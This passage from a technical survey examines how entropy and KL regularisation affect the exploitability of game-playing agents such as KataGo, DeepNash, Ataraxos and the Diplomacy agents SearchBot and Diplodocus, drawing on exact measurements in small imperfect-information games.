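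The formula suggests instead that the search fails because its values are wrong. If the search evaluates a threatened ring as safe, it gives almost the same $Q$ to the saving move as to the alternatives. When all the values are equal, the solution is $y=P$, so the search returns the network's probabilities. A saving move with a network probability of 0.1% then gets about four of 4,096 visits, too few to find a capture several moves later.

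A reference policy from another source may not share the network's blind spots, which is partly why methods that pull search toward human play, such as piKL, are of interest. But a better reference can only increase the number of visits a good move gets, and the search still evaluates the resulting positions with the same network.

AlphaZero's training also resembles R-NaD in outline, because the network learns to imitate the search's visit proportions and then becomes the reference for the next search. The convergence proofs do not apply, however, because they assume accurate payoffs in every position the players might reach, and KataGo's network gives confident but wrong values for rings of stones.

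### Does maximum-entropy training protect against an opponent?

In single-agent reinforcement learning, maximum-entropy methods add an entropy bonus to the reward, and their users often describe the resulting policies as robust. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves two results that support this description. Maximising reward plus entropy also maximises performance under the worst of a limited set of changes to the reward. Maximising a modified reward plus entropy maximises a lower bound on performance under the worst of a limited set of changes to the environment's dynamics. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans et al., 2022) extends the analysis of reward changes to KL penalties and other regularisers.

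For a single decision, the result about rewards takes one line. Let an imaginary adversary subtract $c(a)$ from the reward of each action. Then

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\tau D(\pi\|\rho)=\min_c\ \mathbb E_\pi[r-c]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a\rho(a)\,e^{c(a)/\tau}\le1$$

and the most damaging choice is $c(a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$. The adversary takes the most from the actions that the policy favours most strongly compared with its reference. A policy that spreads its probability has less to lose.

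This helps against an adaptive opponent only if the constraint admits the reward changes that opponent can cause, and in general it doesn't. Because the exponential function is convex, any permitted $c$ must satisfy $\sum_a\rho(a)c(a)\le0$, which means the adversary may not lower the reference policy's average reward. An opponent who can push that average below what the reference policy earned against the training opponent is therefore outside the permitted set, whatever the temperature. With an entropy bonus, the reference policy is uniform play, and most opponents can find a way to do better against it than the training opponent did.

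The worked example shows how large the gap can be. If the row player trains with $\tau=0.1$ against a column player who always plays uniformly, its two actions earn 0.5 and 0 on average, so it learns to choose the first 99.3% of the time. The robustness theorem guarantees it 0.43 under every permitted change. But if the column player always plays the second action, the row player's average payoff falls to −0.99, which makes its exploitability 1.19. When both players learn at the same temperature, the row player's exploitability is only 0.017. The entropy bonus is the same in both cases, so the lower exploitability comes from training against an opponent who also learns.

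Relaxing the constraint enough to allow this opponent lowers the guarantee to about −1, the worst payoff in the game. Raising the temperature works no better in a game such as Go. With a uniform reference over 361 moves, the adversary can subtract at most $\tau\log361$ from any one move's reward. The temperature would have to be 0.34 for this amount to cover the difference between a win and a loss, which is 2. At that temperature, the logit rule would choose a losing move half of the time in a position with one winning move and 360 losing ones.

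The theorems about changed environments have a similar limitation when the opponent is part of the environment. They cover a set of disturbances whose size depends on the entropy term, but an attacker looks for the most damaging legal behaviour, which may fall outside that set. Savas and colleagues also justify their entropy bonus by uncertainty about how the environment works, such as an outdated map, and treat the opponent separately as a player in the game.

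*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for the two kinds of uncertainty. Entropy keeps the equilibrium from changing abruptly when the agent's payoff estimates contain small errors. A risk term guards against changes in other players' behaviour. It evaluates each policy as if the others had shifted to a less favourable mix of actions, with a penalty that grows with the shift. In the paper's main example, the penalty is a KL divergence from the others' current policies. At extreme risk aversion, the agent considers only the worst case. In the worked example, it would then play the exact equilibrium, provided the column player sometimes uses each action.

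That proviso matters in self-play because, under a KL penalty, an agent treats any action its current opponents never take as impossible, however risk-averse it is, and giving more probability to an action they rarely take incurs a large penalty. If an agent's training partners never build rings, this caution offers little protection against ring attacks. Gonzales and colleagues tested their method in coordination games by pairing agents from separate training runs. They did not test it against attackers trained to exploit the agents.

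One guarantee covers an opponent who adapts, but it applies to a player who keeps learning. Cen and colleagues consider a player who follows their entropy-regularised update against any sequence of opposing policies, even one chosen adversarially. With a suitable temperature, the player's total shortfall from the best fixed policy in hindsight grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T\log T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average shortfall tends to zero. Because the best fixed policy earns at least the value of the game, the player's average payoff is also at least that value in the long run.

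The player must learn the exact average payoff of every action after each round, which is feasible in a small matrix game but not in Go. The guarantee also allows heavy losses early on. Still, the theorem gives some support to Tseng and colleagues' suggestion that a program should keep learning while under attack.

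## Exact measurements in small games

The theorems about entropy and KL terms assume exact payoffs and mostly apply to games small enough to store an entry for every situation. Neural networks learn from sampled games and have to generalise, so only experiments can show whether regularisation makes them less exploitable. In small games, researchers can measure exploitability exactly instead of relying on a trained attacker.

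### Seven learning methods compared

Most exact measurements of exploitability come from tiny games, usually Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. An information state is everything a player has seen and done before one decision. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) made exact calculation practical for five games with 6 to 27 million information states each.

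Rudolph and colleagues wanted to test whether well-tuned generic policy-gradient methods would match or beat more elaborate algorithms designed for games with hidden information. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when it earns more than expected. Plain versions can cycle in self-play, so researchers had developed the elaborate algorithms, and their papers usually reported that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard policy-gradient method, did worse. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had been poorly tuned, because researchers had expected it to fail and its usual settings come from single-agent problems and include very little entropy regularisation.

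Four of the five games are versions of tic-tac-toe or Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. In all four, players can't see each other's moves. A player who chooses an occupied cell tries again, or loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions. The fifth game is Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which each player rolls two five-sided dice.

| Game | States | Information states | Value to the first player |
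|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

The software stores the probabilities of each player's sequences of actions, which take up about a thousandth as much space as the whole game tree. One measurement takes less than two minutes, so the team could test thousands of trained policies. They define exploitability as the average amount a best response wins if it plays each side half of the time, which equals half of NashConv. In these games it ranges from 0 to 1.

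They compared seven methods:

- NFSP (neural fictitious self-play) trains one network to beat the opponent's average past play and another to imitate the average of its own past best responses. The second network is the final policy.
- PSRO (policy-space response oracles) builds up a population by repeatedly adding a best response to a mixture of the policies it already contains.
- ESCHER is a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving poker games. It estimates how much better each action would have done than the current policy, and plays actions with high accumulated regret more often.
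- R-NaD uses self-play with a KL penalty toward a reference that it periodically resets to the current policy.
- PPO limits the size of each policy update and adds an entropy bonus.
- PPG (phasic policy gradient) alternates updates like PPO's with phases of extra training for the value estimates.
- MMD (magnetic mirror descent) is PPO in this study, with an added KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The entropy bonus acts as a pull toward a uniform magnet.

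For each method and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings, with three training runs of 10 million steps per combination. They then trained the best five combinations ten more times each from new random seeds, so that a lucky run in the first stage could not determine the result. In total, this took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 processor-hours.

PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability overall, with roughly equal scores. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO found an exact equilibrium of Dark Hex in some runs but did badly elsewhere.

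Rudolph and colleagues found that PSRO's exploitability in the four board games was between 0.72 and 0.80 at the tenth percentile of its 50 combinations and about 0.99 or 1 at the median. In a check of their MMD code, approximate exploitability was about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. If there were no draws, an opponent that won 0.14 a game on average would win 57% of its games. A version of counterfactual regret minimisation that stores every information state separately reached 0.0004 and 0.001 in these games, so the policies from the best neural methods were still far from unexploitable.

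In direct matches, the policy-gradient methods also did best. The table shows MMD's average winnings per game when each method plays first in half of the games.

| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

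R-NaD came close to the policy-gradient methods in some games and lost to them in others. Results between PPO, PPG and MMD were all within 0.03 of a draw, although a best response could beat any of them by much more.

R-NaD's weak results are surprising because, in theory, it can remove the bias that a fixed magnet leaves in MMD. But that theory describes the policy after learning has converged, and in preliminary runs every method was still becoming less exploitable after 10 million steps. Speed of learning may therefore have mattered more than the final bias.

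The comparison may also slightly favour the policy-gradient methods. Rudolph and colleagues had already found that larger entropy bonuses helped these methods, so they chose the entropy coefficient at random around 0.05, a value from Sokota and colleagues' earlier work on MMD. For the other methods, they mostly started from the published defaults, some of which were meant for Leduc poker. They acknowledge that better settings may lie outside the range they searched. They also tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although many variants exist. When they widened the range for PSRO, allowing up to 160,000 training games per best response instead of 8,000, its exploitability rose.

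### How much entropy helped

The entropy coefficient, which sets the weight of the bonus, took one of seven values: 0.00625, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. Average exploitability across the five games and three policy-gradient methods was lowest with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults for PPO in seven widely used software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who relied on those defaults probably compared their new algorithms with a badly configured PPO.

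Rudolph and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts exploitability from the settings. The entropy coefficient was the most important setting for 13 of the 15 combinations of game and policy-gradient method. In the other two, both in Dark Hex, it came second to the learning rate. The first player in Dark Hex can always win without randomising, so an equilibrium doesn't require a random policy.

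This is good evidence that the size of the bonus matters, but it does not isolate the effect of entropy, because all the settings varied together. The team drew the settings independently, so the others should roughly balance out across the hundred or so combinations at each value of the coefficient. However, no run had a coefficient of zero, so the study does not measure how much less exploitable a policy is with the bonus than without it.

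The best coefficient may also depend on how long training lasts. Each run kept the coefficient constant, and a constant bonus normally leaves a permanent bias, so a large bonus that helps over 10 million steps could hurt over a billion.

The comparison does roughly test one KL term. MMD differs from PPO only in penalising moves away from the previous policy, and the two performed about equally well. PPO already limits the size of its updates, so the extra penalty apparently added little. A pull toward a fixed reference is a different kind of penalty, which the study tested only as the entropy bonus.

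Randomness also makes learning noisier. PPO estimates an action's value from what happened afterwards, which depends partly on the later actions the policy sampled. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) replaced this estimate with one that averages over the later actions the policy could have taken. The resulting algorithm lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of MMD, PPG and two forms of PPO. Some of regularised agents' exploitability therefore comes from noisy learning, which a different temperature would not necessarily fix.

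### Which reference policy to use

An entropy bonus pulls toward every action equally, including useless ones. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, tested a reference that follows the policy instead. If $\theta$ stands for the policy network's weights, the reference network's weights change after each update according to

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\beta\,\theta$$

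where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the reference follows. As the policy stops using a bad action, the reference gradually stops recommending it. The reference also retains some of the policy's earlier behaviour, which discourages the policy from abandoning one strategy for another as it cycles.

The experiments used three small games: an uneven form of rock-paper-scissors, the poker game Kuhn, and four-card Goofspiel, in which players bid for prizes. Each game had three versions:

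- The standard version has the ordinary rules.
- The forfeit version adds an action that costs more than any loss in the standard game.
- In the control version, a player has to walk across a grid to carry out an action and forfeits if time runs out first.

The baselines were two versions of PPO with an entropy bonus that shrank during training. In standard rock-paper-scissors, all the methods ended about equally exploitable. When Maidment and colleagues added only the forfeit action, the moving reference did better. In the control version it converged within 2 million steps, while one baseline learned almost nothing for about 7 million and the other stayed highly exploitable throughout.

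The policies' paths suggest a reason. While the entropy bonus is strong, the player wanders around the grid and forfeits. Once the bonus is weak enough for the player to reach its targets, it is too weak to keep the player mixing between rock, paper and scissors, and the policy settles close to a single action. Most legal moves in a typical Go position are bad, as in the control version, so a uniform reference may work poorly there too. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reference, because the weight of the KL penalty stayed constant while the baselines' entropy bonuses shrank.

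*GARIP* (2026) tests another reference based on a running average. With every method at its default settings, the paper reports a NashConv of 0.076 in Kuhn poker, compared with 0.30 for R-NaD and 0.54 for MMD. In Leduc poker the figures are 0.074, 0.23 and 0.55. Tuning accounts for at least part of such differences, because R-NaD matched the new method in randomly generated matrix games once tuned. R-NaD beats MMD in both poker games, but MMD usually did better in Rudolph and colleagues' larger games after both had been tuned. A ranking at default settings is therefore weak evidence about which kind of regularisation is best.

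A reference can also change how a policy plays without making it more or less exploitable. Some games have many equilibria, all with zero exploitability, and entropy mainly determines which one the player learns. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) reports self-play experiments in five such games with a uniform reference. The policies ended at or near the most random equilibrium, with median exploitabilities between about 0.00001 and 0.001.

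*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) studies agents that learn by imitating experts. In a simple game of tag, raising the entropy temperature tended to lower an upper bound on how much a player could gain by deviating. The paper cautions that the gain itself does not necessarily fall, because the bound may be loose.

### Why search can backfire when information is hidden

The seven methods in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison choose moves without searching ahead. Adding search is riskier in games with hidden information than in Go, even if the search evaluates every position correctly.

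In Go, both players see the whole position, so the best move does not depend on how the position arose. A program can search from the current position and ignore the rest of the game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that this method is sound with perfect information, but that when information is hidden it is no longer guaranteed to be sound and can produce highly exploitable policies in practice.

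In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent chooses first and the choice is visible, the best reply is easy to find. Paper is the best reply to rock, regardless of how often the opponent would have chosen paper or scissors.

If the choice is hidden, the search has to assume a probability for each option. If it assumes the equilibrium probabilities, every reply looks equally good, as in the matching-pennies example, so the search may settle on always playing rock, which raises the player's exploitability from 0 to 1. A slightly inaccurate assumption has the same effect. If the search assumes that the opponent plays paper 34% of the time and the other two 33% each, its best reply is always scissors, which gains an average of 0.01 a game against the assumed opponent but loses 1 a game to an opponent who always plays rock.

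*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) describes unsafe subgame solving, in which the search starts from a blueprint and assumes that both players have followed it so far. The method sometimes produces policies with low exploitability, but does not guarantee this.

Safe methods allow for an opponent who has played differently. One common method, the resolving gadget, works as follows:

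1. For each hand the opponent might hold, calculate the most the opponent could earn with it against the blueprint.
2. Add a decision at the start of the search, where an opponent with that hand can either take this amount and stop or continue playing.
3. Solve the enlarged game and use the searching player's part of the solution.

In hidden rock-paper-scissors with an evenly mixed blueprint, the opponent can stop and receive 0, whichever hand it has chosen. If the searching player always plays rock, an opponent with paper continues and wins 1, while an opponent with scissors stops to avoid losing, so the searching player does worse overall than with the blueprint. Only an even mixture ensures that no hand gains by continuing, so the search has to return that mixture.

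The same reasoning applies to larger games. The searching player can always limit each hand to its stopping amount by playing the blueprint, so an exact solution never gives any hand more than that. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) states the resulting guarantee that the new policy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

This kind of search normally has to include every state consistent with the players' common knowledge. That is feasible in poker, but many other games have far too many such states. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang, 2021) proposed searching a smaller set. The paper proves that this can raise exploitability without further safeguards, but it lowered exploitability in all the medium-sized games tested. A depth-limited version produced a strong program for dark chess, in which players see only part of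 the board.

### Training a policy during play

Kubicek and colleagues replaced the usual search with further training of a neural network. At each decision, their program does the following:

1. It makes a temporary copy of the blueprint network.
2. Another network generates hidden states that fit what the player has observed.
3. The program plays out the game from these states and trains the copy on the results, using R-NaD.
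4. When the time is up, the copy chooses the move.

Later decisions in the same game continue from the updated network, and the program restores the blueprint before the next game. Without this reset, training for one situation changed the network's behaviour in others and made it weaker overall.

The unsafe version generates states as if both players had followed the blueprint, which is also the fixed reference for the KL penalty in the main experiments. The safe version adds a small network that represents the opponent's choice to stop or continue. This version estimates the opponent's payoff for stopping by assuming that both players follow the blueprint. That makes the search less cautious, but the safety guarantee no longer strictly applies because it requires the payoff to be computed from a best response.

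In the rock-paper-scissors example, weakening the KL penalty towards the fixed reference makes the optimised policy more exploitable. Suppose both the blueprint and the assumed opponent play paper 34% of the time and rock and scissors 33% each. The blueprint's exploitability is 0.01. After full optimisation, the policy's exploitability is 0.026 with the experiments' KL weight of 0.2, 0.19 with a weight of 0.02, and 1 with no KL penalty.

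Kubicek and colleagues found the same pattern with trained networks. They started from blueprints with exploitability below 0.02 in rock-paper-scissors and an uneven form of matching pennies. With a fixed reference, the policy stayed near equilibrium, and lowering the weight let it move closer to an exploitable best response. When the reference followed the policy, as it does in ordinary R-NaD training, exploitability kept growing. With the safe method, exploitability rose at first and then settled slightly above the blueprint's level. The initial rise occurred because the extra network started from random weights.

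Kubicek and colleagues next tested Leduc poker, five-card Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship. For each game, they took blueprints from near the start, the middle and the end of training. They gave the program 2, 5 or 10 seconds per decision, applied the extra training at every decision, and computed the exact exploitability of the combined policy. All the methods reduced the exploitability of the highly exploitable blueprints, and the safe method reduced it most. With the strongest blueprints in Leduc and Goofspiel, however, the safe method slightly increased exploitability, even when given more time. They suggest that training had not converged at earlier decisions and that sampling and value estimates added noise.

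They also tested larger versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, where exploitability cannot be measured exactly. In Battleship, a program that did extra training during play won more than 80% of games against one that had spent the same extra time training its blueprint from the start of the game. The unsafe method often did better than the safe one in these matches, although the safe method had reduced exploitability more in the small games when starting from weak blueprints. A designer who compared the two methods only by their results against this opponent might choose the more exploitable one.

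### How far the results apply to Go

Small games are useful for finding causes. Maidment and colleagues could add one useless action and measure exactly what changed.

But policies trained in small games may not make the errors that matter in large ones. Rudolph and colleagues criticise Leduc poker as a test because the network repeatedly meets the same few hundred situations and only has to learn precise probabilities for them. In a large game, it has to play well in situations it has never seen. Their own games partly address this problem. Three of them have more than 15 million information states, so a run of 10 million steps cannot visit every state, and a best response can exploit errors in the states the run missed.

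A 3×3 board is too small for anything like the rings that KataGo misjudges. Rudolph and colleagues' agents also did not search, so their results do not show whether a larger entropy bonus would prevent such errors in a program that searches.

The games also differ from Go in whether optimal play requires randomising. Except in Dark Hex, where the first player has a sure win, players generally must randomise because information is hidden, so an entropy bonus pushes the policy toward the randomness that an equilibrium needs. Go has optimal policies that never randomise. An entropy bonus could still help a Go program by exposing it to more varied positions during training, but exact measurements in these small games do not test that.

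## Regularised agents in Stratego and Diplomacy

Stratego and Diplomacy are far too large for anyone to compute an exact best response, so developers have judged their agents mainly by matches against people and other programs. In Stratego, the KL term helps self-play settle on an equilibrium, while in Diplomacy it keeps an agent's play close to human play.

### DeepNash

In Stratego, two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces of different ranks and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Each player has more than 10<sup>33</sup> arrangements to choose from, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so the search methods that work in poker are impractical in Stratego.

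In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's agent DeepNash to play without search. It learned by R-NaD, the form of self-play that penalises players for departing from a reference policy and periodically resets that reference. One convolutional network learned both to arrange and to move the pieces.

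Perolat and colleagues reset the reference policy every 10,000 training steps at first and every 100,000 later, for about 160 resets in total. They kept the weight of the KL term at 0.2. Each training step used 768 complete games, so the whole run used about 5.5 billion games if none was used twice.

The trained policy still had a flaw. The network gives every legal move some probability, including moves that throw away a won game. If the chance of such a blunder is 0.1% per move, the chance of at least one in 500 moves is 39%. An opponent who knows this can avoid fights, make waiting moves and let the blunder come. Perolat and colleagues therefore filtered the probabilities:

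1. Remove every action with a probability below 3% and rescale the rest.
2. Starting with the most likely action, round each probability up to a multiple of 1/16, and stop when the total reaches 1.

For example, probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% become 93.75%, 6.25% and zero. The last phase of training used a similar filter, so the network also learned to evaluate positions under filtered play. Too strict a filter would make the agent predictable, and so exploitable in another way.

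Vincent de Boer, a former Stratego world champion and co-author of the DeepNash paper, played successive versions of DeepNash and found further mistakes, which the team added rules to prevent. One rule looks two moves ahead and removes a move if even an optimistic estimate of its value is clearly below the value of the current position. Another tracks what DeepNash can infer about the opponent's pieces when the opponent does not attack. Both rules seemed to prevent mistakes against people, but neither significantly raised DeepNash's win rate against a copy without it, so games between copies were a poor way to find the agent's errors, as they were in Go.

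DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online platform for the game, and ranked third both for the year and all time. Its win rate in those matches was 84%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

DeepMind (2022) called DeepNash's play "very hard for an opponent to exploit" and cited its Gravon ranking as evidence. Perolat and colleagues claim that training converged to an approximate equilibrium, but give no figure for how close it came. They point out that estimating a best response during training is intractable in Stratego. One could still train an attacker against the finished agent, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, but the DeepNash team tested their agent only against people and existing programs.

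### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*) introduced Ataraxos, a stronger Stratego agent that cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Sokota also led the work on magnetic mirror descent, and Ataraxos applies the central lesson of that work, that the size of each policy update should match the strength of the regularisation.

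Training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, and both shrink over time, so that the agent learns quickly at first and ends with less bias. The convergence theorem for magnetic mirror descent does not cover this schedule.

Ataraxos also searches before each move:

1. A separate network, trained on the agent's self-play games, generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
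2. The program tries candidate moves against each of these possibilities, plays on with its own policy, and evaluates the positions it reaches.
3. It treats the resulting estimates as if they came from training and makes one more policy update, for the current decision only.
4. It selects a move from the updated policy.

This update changes the policy much less than always picking the move with the highest estimate, the rule that made search exploitable in hidden rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the policy plays each of two moves half the time, and the search values the first 0.1 higher. One step of mirror descent with a step size of 1 and no pull toward a reference policy raises the first move's probability only to 52.5%. The guesses about hidden pieces could still be a weakness, because they come from self-play games and may be inaccurate for an opponent who arranges pieces unusually.

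Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, whom Sokota and colleagues describe as the most decorated Stratego player ever. It won 15, lost one and drew four. The researchers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, spread out the games partly so that he could look for weaknesses, and paid him extra for wins and draws. This makes the series a better test of exploitability than a ladder, where each opponent may play only a few games. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 a game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so his results do not show that Ataraxos is exploitable.

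At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. A version for Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces a side, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. These opponents played in a wider range of styles, but none was an attacker trained against the program.

### Why equilibrium is not enough in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them together. A player usually needs others' help to advance, though only one can win outright. The agents described here play the "no-press" version, in which players can communicate only through their orders. Under a common scoring rule, a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. The seven scores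 add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%.

The guarantee that an equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game holds only with two players. With more, the policy can lose to opponents who act together, as a three-player game shows. Each player chooses heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by deviating alone, so this is an equilibrium, and everyone averages zero. But if two players agree always to choose heads, a third who still chooses at random is the odd one out half of the time and loses an average of 1 a game.

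Players can also lose by following different equilibria. "Everyone chooses heads" and "everyone chooses tails" are both equilibria of the same game. An agent that learned to choose heads in self-play loses 2 per game if it joins two players who always choose tails.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with DORA, an earlier agent that learned by self-play without human games. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, and it did well in the full game among copies of itself. Against six people, its average score was only 13%. Six opponents who follow conventions different from an agent's own can leave it in a poor position even if none of them is trying to exploit it.

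### Attacks on SearchBot

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, which starts from a blueprint policy that imitates human games. On each turn, it takes the orders to which the blueprint gives the highest probability and computes an approximate equilibrium among them, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards. SearchBot has no KL penalty, but limiting its choice of orders also keeps it near human play. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, it scored 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players.

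Gray and colleagues also measured exploitability, which they define as the average amount one player can gain by switching to a best response while the other six keep playing the agent's policy. This doesn't measure how much a lone agent could lose to six hostile players.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train an attacker. SearchBot needs at least a minute per turn, so training against it directly was too slow, and they instead trained a faster network to imitate SearchBot and attacked that clone. They then invited the first- and second-placed players at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses over 35 games against each bot. The table shows the attackers' average scores, along with those of BRBot, a program that chooses its best orders assuming everyone else follows the blueprint.

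| One attacker | Against six blueprints | Against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| Expert humans | 22.5% | 5.7% |
| Trained attacker | at least 54% | at least 42% (clone only) |
| BRBot | 69.3% | 11.1% |

Gray and colleagues conclude that SearchBot is much less exploitable than the blueprint and that experts could not exploit it. The second claim holds for these two experts, but their results against the blueprint show how much human testers can miss. They scored 8 percentage points above the average of 14.3%, while the trained attacker scored 40 points above it. The humans had therefore found about a fifth of a weakness that a trained attacker could find, so their failure against SearchBot is weak evidence that it has no large weakness. BRBot's low score against SearchBot is not much stronger evidence, since BRBot was designed to beat the blueprint. (It also faced a less random version of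 the blueprint than the other two attackers did.)

The clone's losses do not prove that SearchBot is exploitable either. Gray and colleagues think SearchBot is almost certainly harder to exploit, which is plausible because the clone plays worse and does not search. But they did not train an attacker against SearchBot.

A third test measured exploitability within the search and found that the computed policies were close to equilibrium for a single turn. The calculation includes only the orders under consideration and assumes that everyone follows the blueprint on later turns, so it leaves out options that a real attacker has.

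### How piKL uses human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added an explicit KL penalty to this kind of search. Their method, piKL, takes as its reference policy $\rho$ a network trained to imitate people. Each player $i$ maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda D(\pi_i\|\rho_i)$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets the cost of departing from human play. In Diplomacy, the search on each turn works as follows:

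1. Sample up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from a policy network.
2. Draw one set for each player from that player's current policy, and use a value network to estimate what each alternative would have earned against the others' choices.
3. Update the average estimated payoff $Q(a)$ of every action.
4. Recalculate every player's policy and repeat from step 2.

In Bakhtin and colleagues' notation, the policy for iteration $t$ is

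$$\pi_i^t(a)\propto\exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)+\lambda\log\rho_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}+\lambda}\right\}$$

The temperature $\kappa$ falls towards zero as the search continues, and the policy approaches $\rho_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the second earns 0.05 more. With $\lambda=0.1$, piKL plays the better action 15% of the time. With $\lambda=0.01$, it does so 94% of the time. piKL reproduces the human policy, including its mistakes, when $\lambda$ is very large, and almost ignores it when $\lambda$ is very small.

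Jacob and colleagues prove that the final policy's divergence from the reference is at most proportional to $1/\lambda$. They also prove that piKL approximates a Nash equilibrium of the original game, with an error that depends on $\lambda$, but this second theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games and so does not apply to Diplomacy.

With $\lambda=0.1$, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With $\lambda=0.001$, it scored slightly more than search without the KL penalty and predicted people better. In a varied pool of programs it averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar agent without the penalty. This lead is small given the standard error of 0.7 points on each figure.

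### A range of weights, and a human tournament

People differ in how carefully they play, so a single $\lambda$ may describe them poorly. Bakhtin and colleagues' version, DiL-piKL, draws each player's $\lambda$ from a distribution at every iteration. High values represent players who stick to common human moves, and low values represent players who choose the moves that score best. During a game, $\lambda$ is 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 with equal probability.

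The agent uses this range to predict what everyone will do, then chooses its own orders with $\lambda=0.0001$ on every turn except the first. At that weight, an advantage of 0.001 in expected score can outweigh a human preference of 22,000 to one. The penalty therefore mainly affects how the agent models its opponents and has little direct effect on which of the orders under consideration it chooses.

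Bakhtin and colleagues combined DiL-piKL with self-play to train two agents called Diplodocus, and kept the same human reference throughout training. They then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one program and six humans in each game. The players knew that a program was present but not which player it was. The table lists the programs among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

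| Program | Average score | Standard error | Elo rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot (newly trained version) | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The two Diplodocus agents trained with different ranges of $\lambda$. A new agent, BRBot, learned an approximate best response to a network that imitates people. Bakhtin and colleagues note that, with errors this large, the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or even than BRBot. The difference between Diplodocus and BRBot was clearer in a population of other programs, where the Diplodocus agents scored 28–29% and BRBot scored 18%.

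These are results about average strength. Because the players were anonymous, people had little opportunity to study Diplodocus and plan an attack on it.

### Why human-like play can be exploitable

When a KL term is used to help training converge, its influence on the final policy gradually fades, because the reference follows the policy (in R-NaD) or the regularisation weakens (in Ataraxos). piKL keeps its reference fixed because the designer wants to preserve or predict human play. If people make exploitable mistakes, the penalty discourages the agent from correcting them.

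In rock-paper-scissors, stronger regularisation towards an exploitable human policy makes piKL players more exploitable. Suppose people follow the earlier 50/25/25 policy, which favours rock and has an exploitability of 0.25. When two piKL players use it as their reference, each has an exploitability at equilibrium of about 0.24 with $\lambda=1$ and 0.03 with $\lambda=0.1$.

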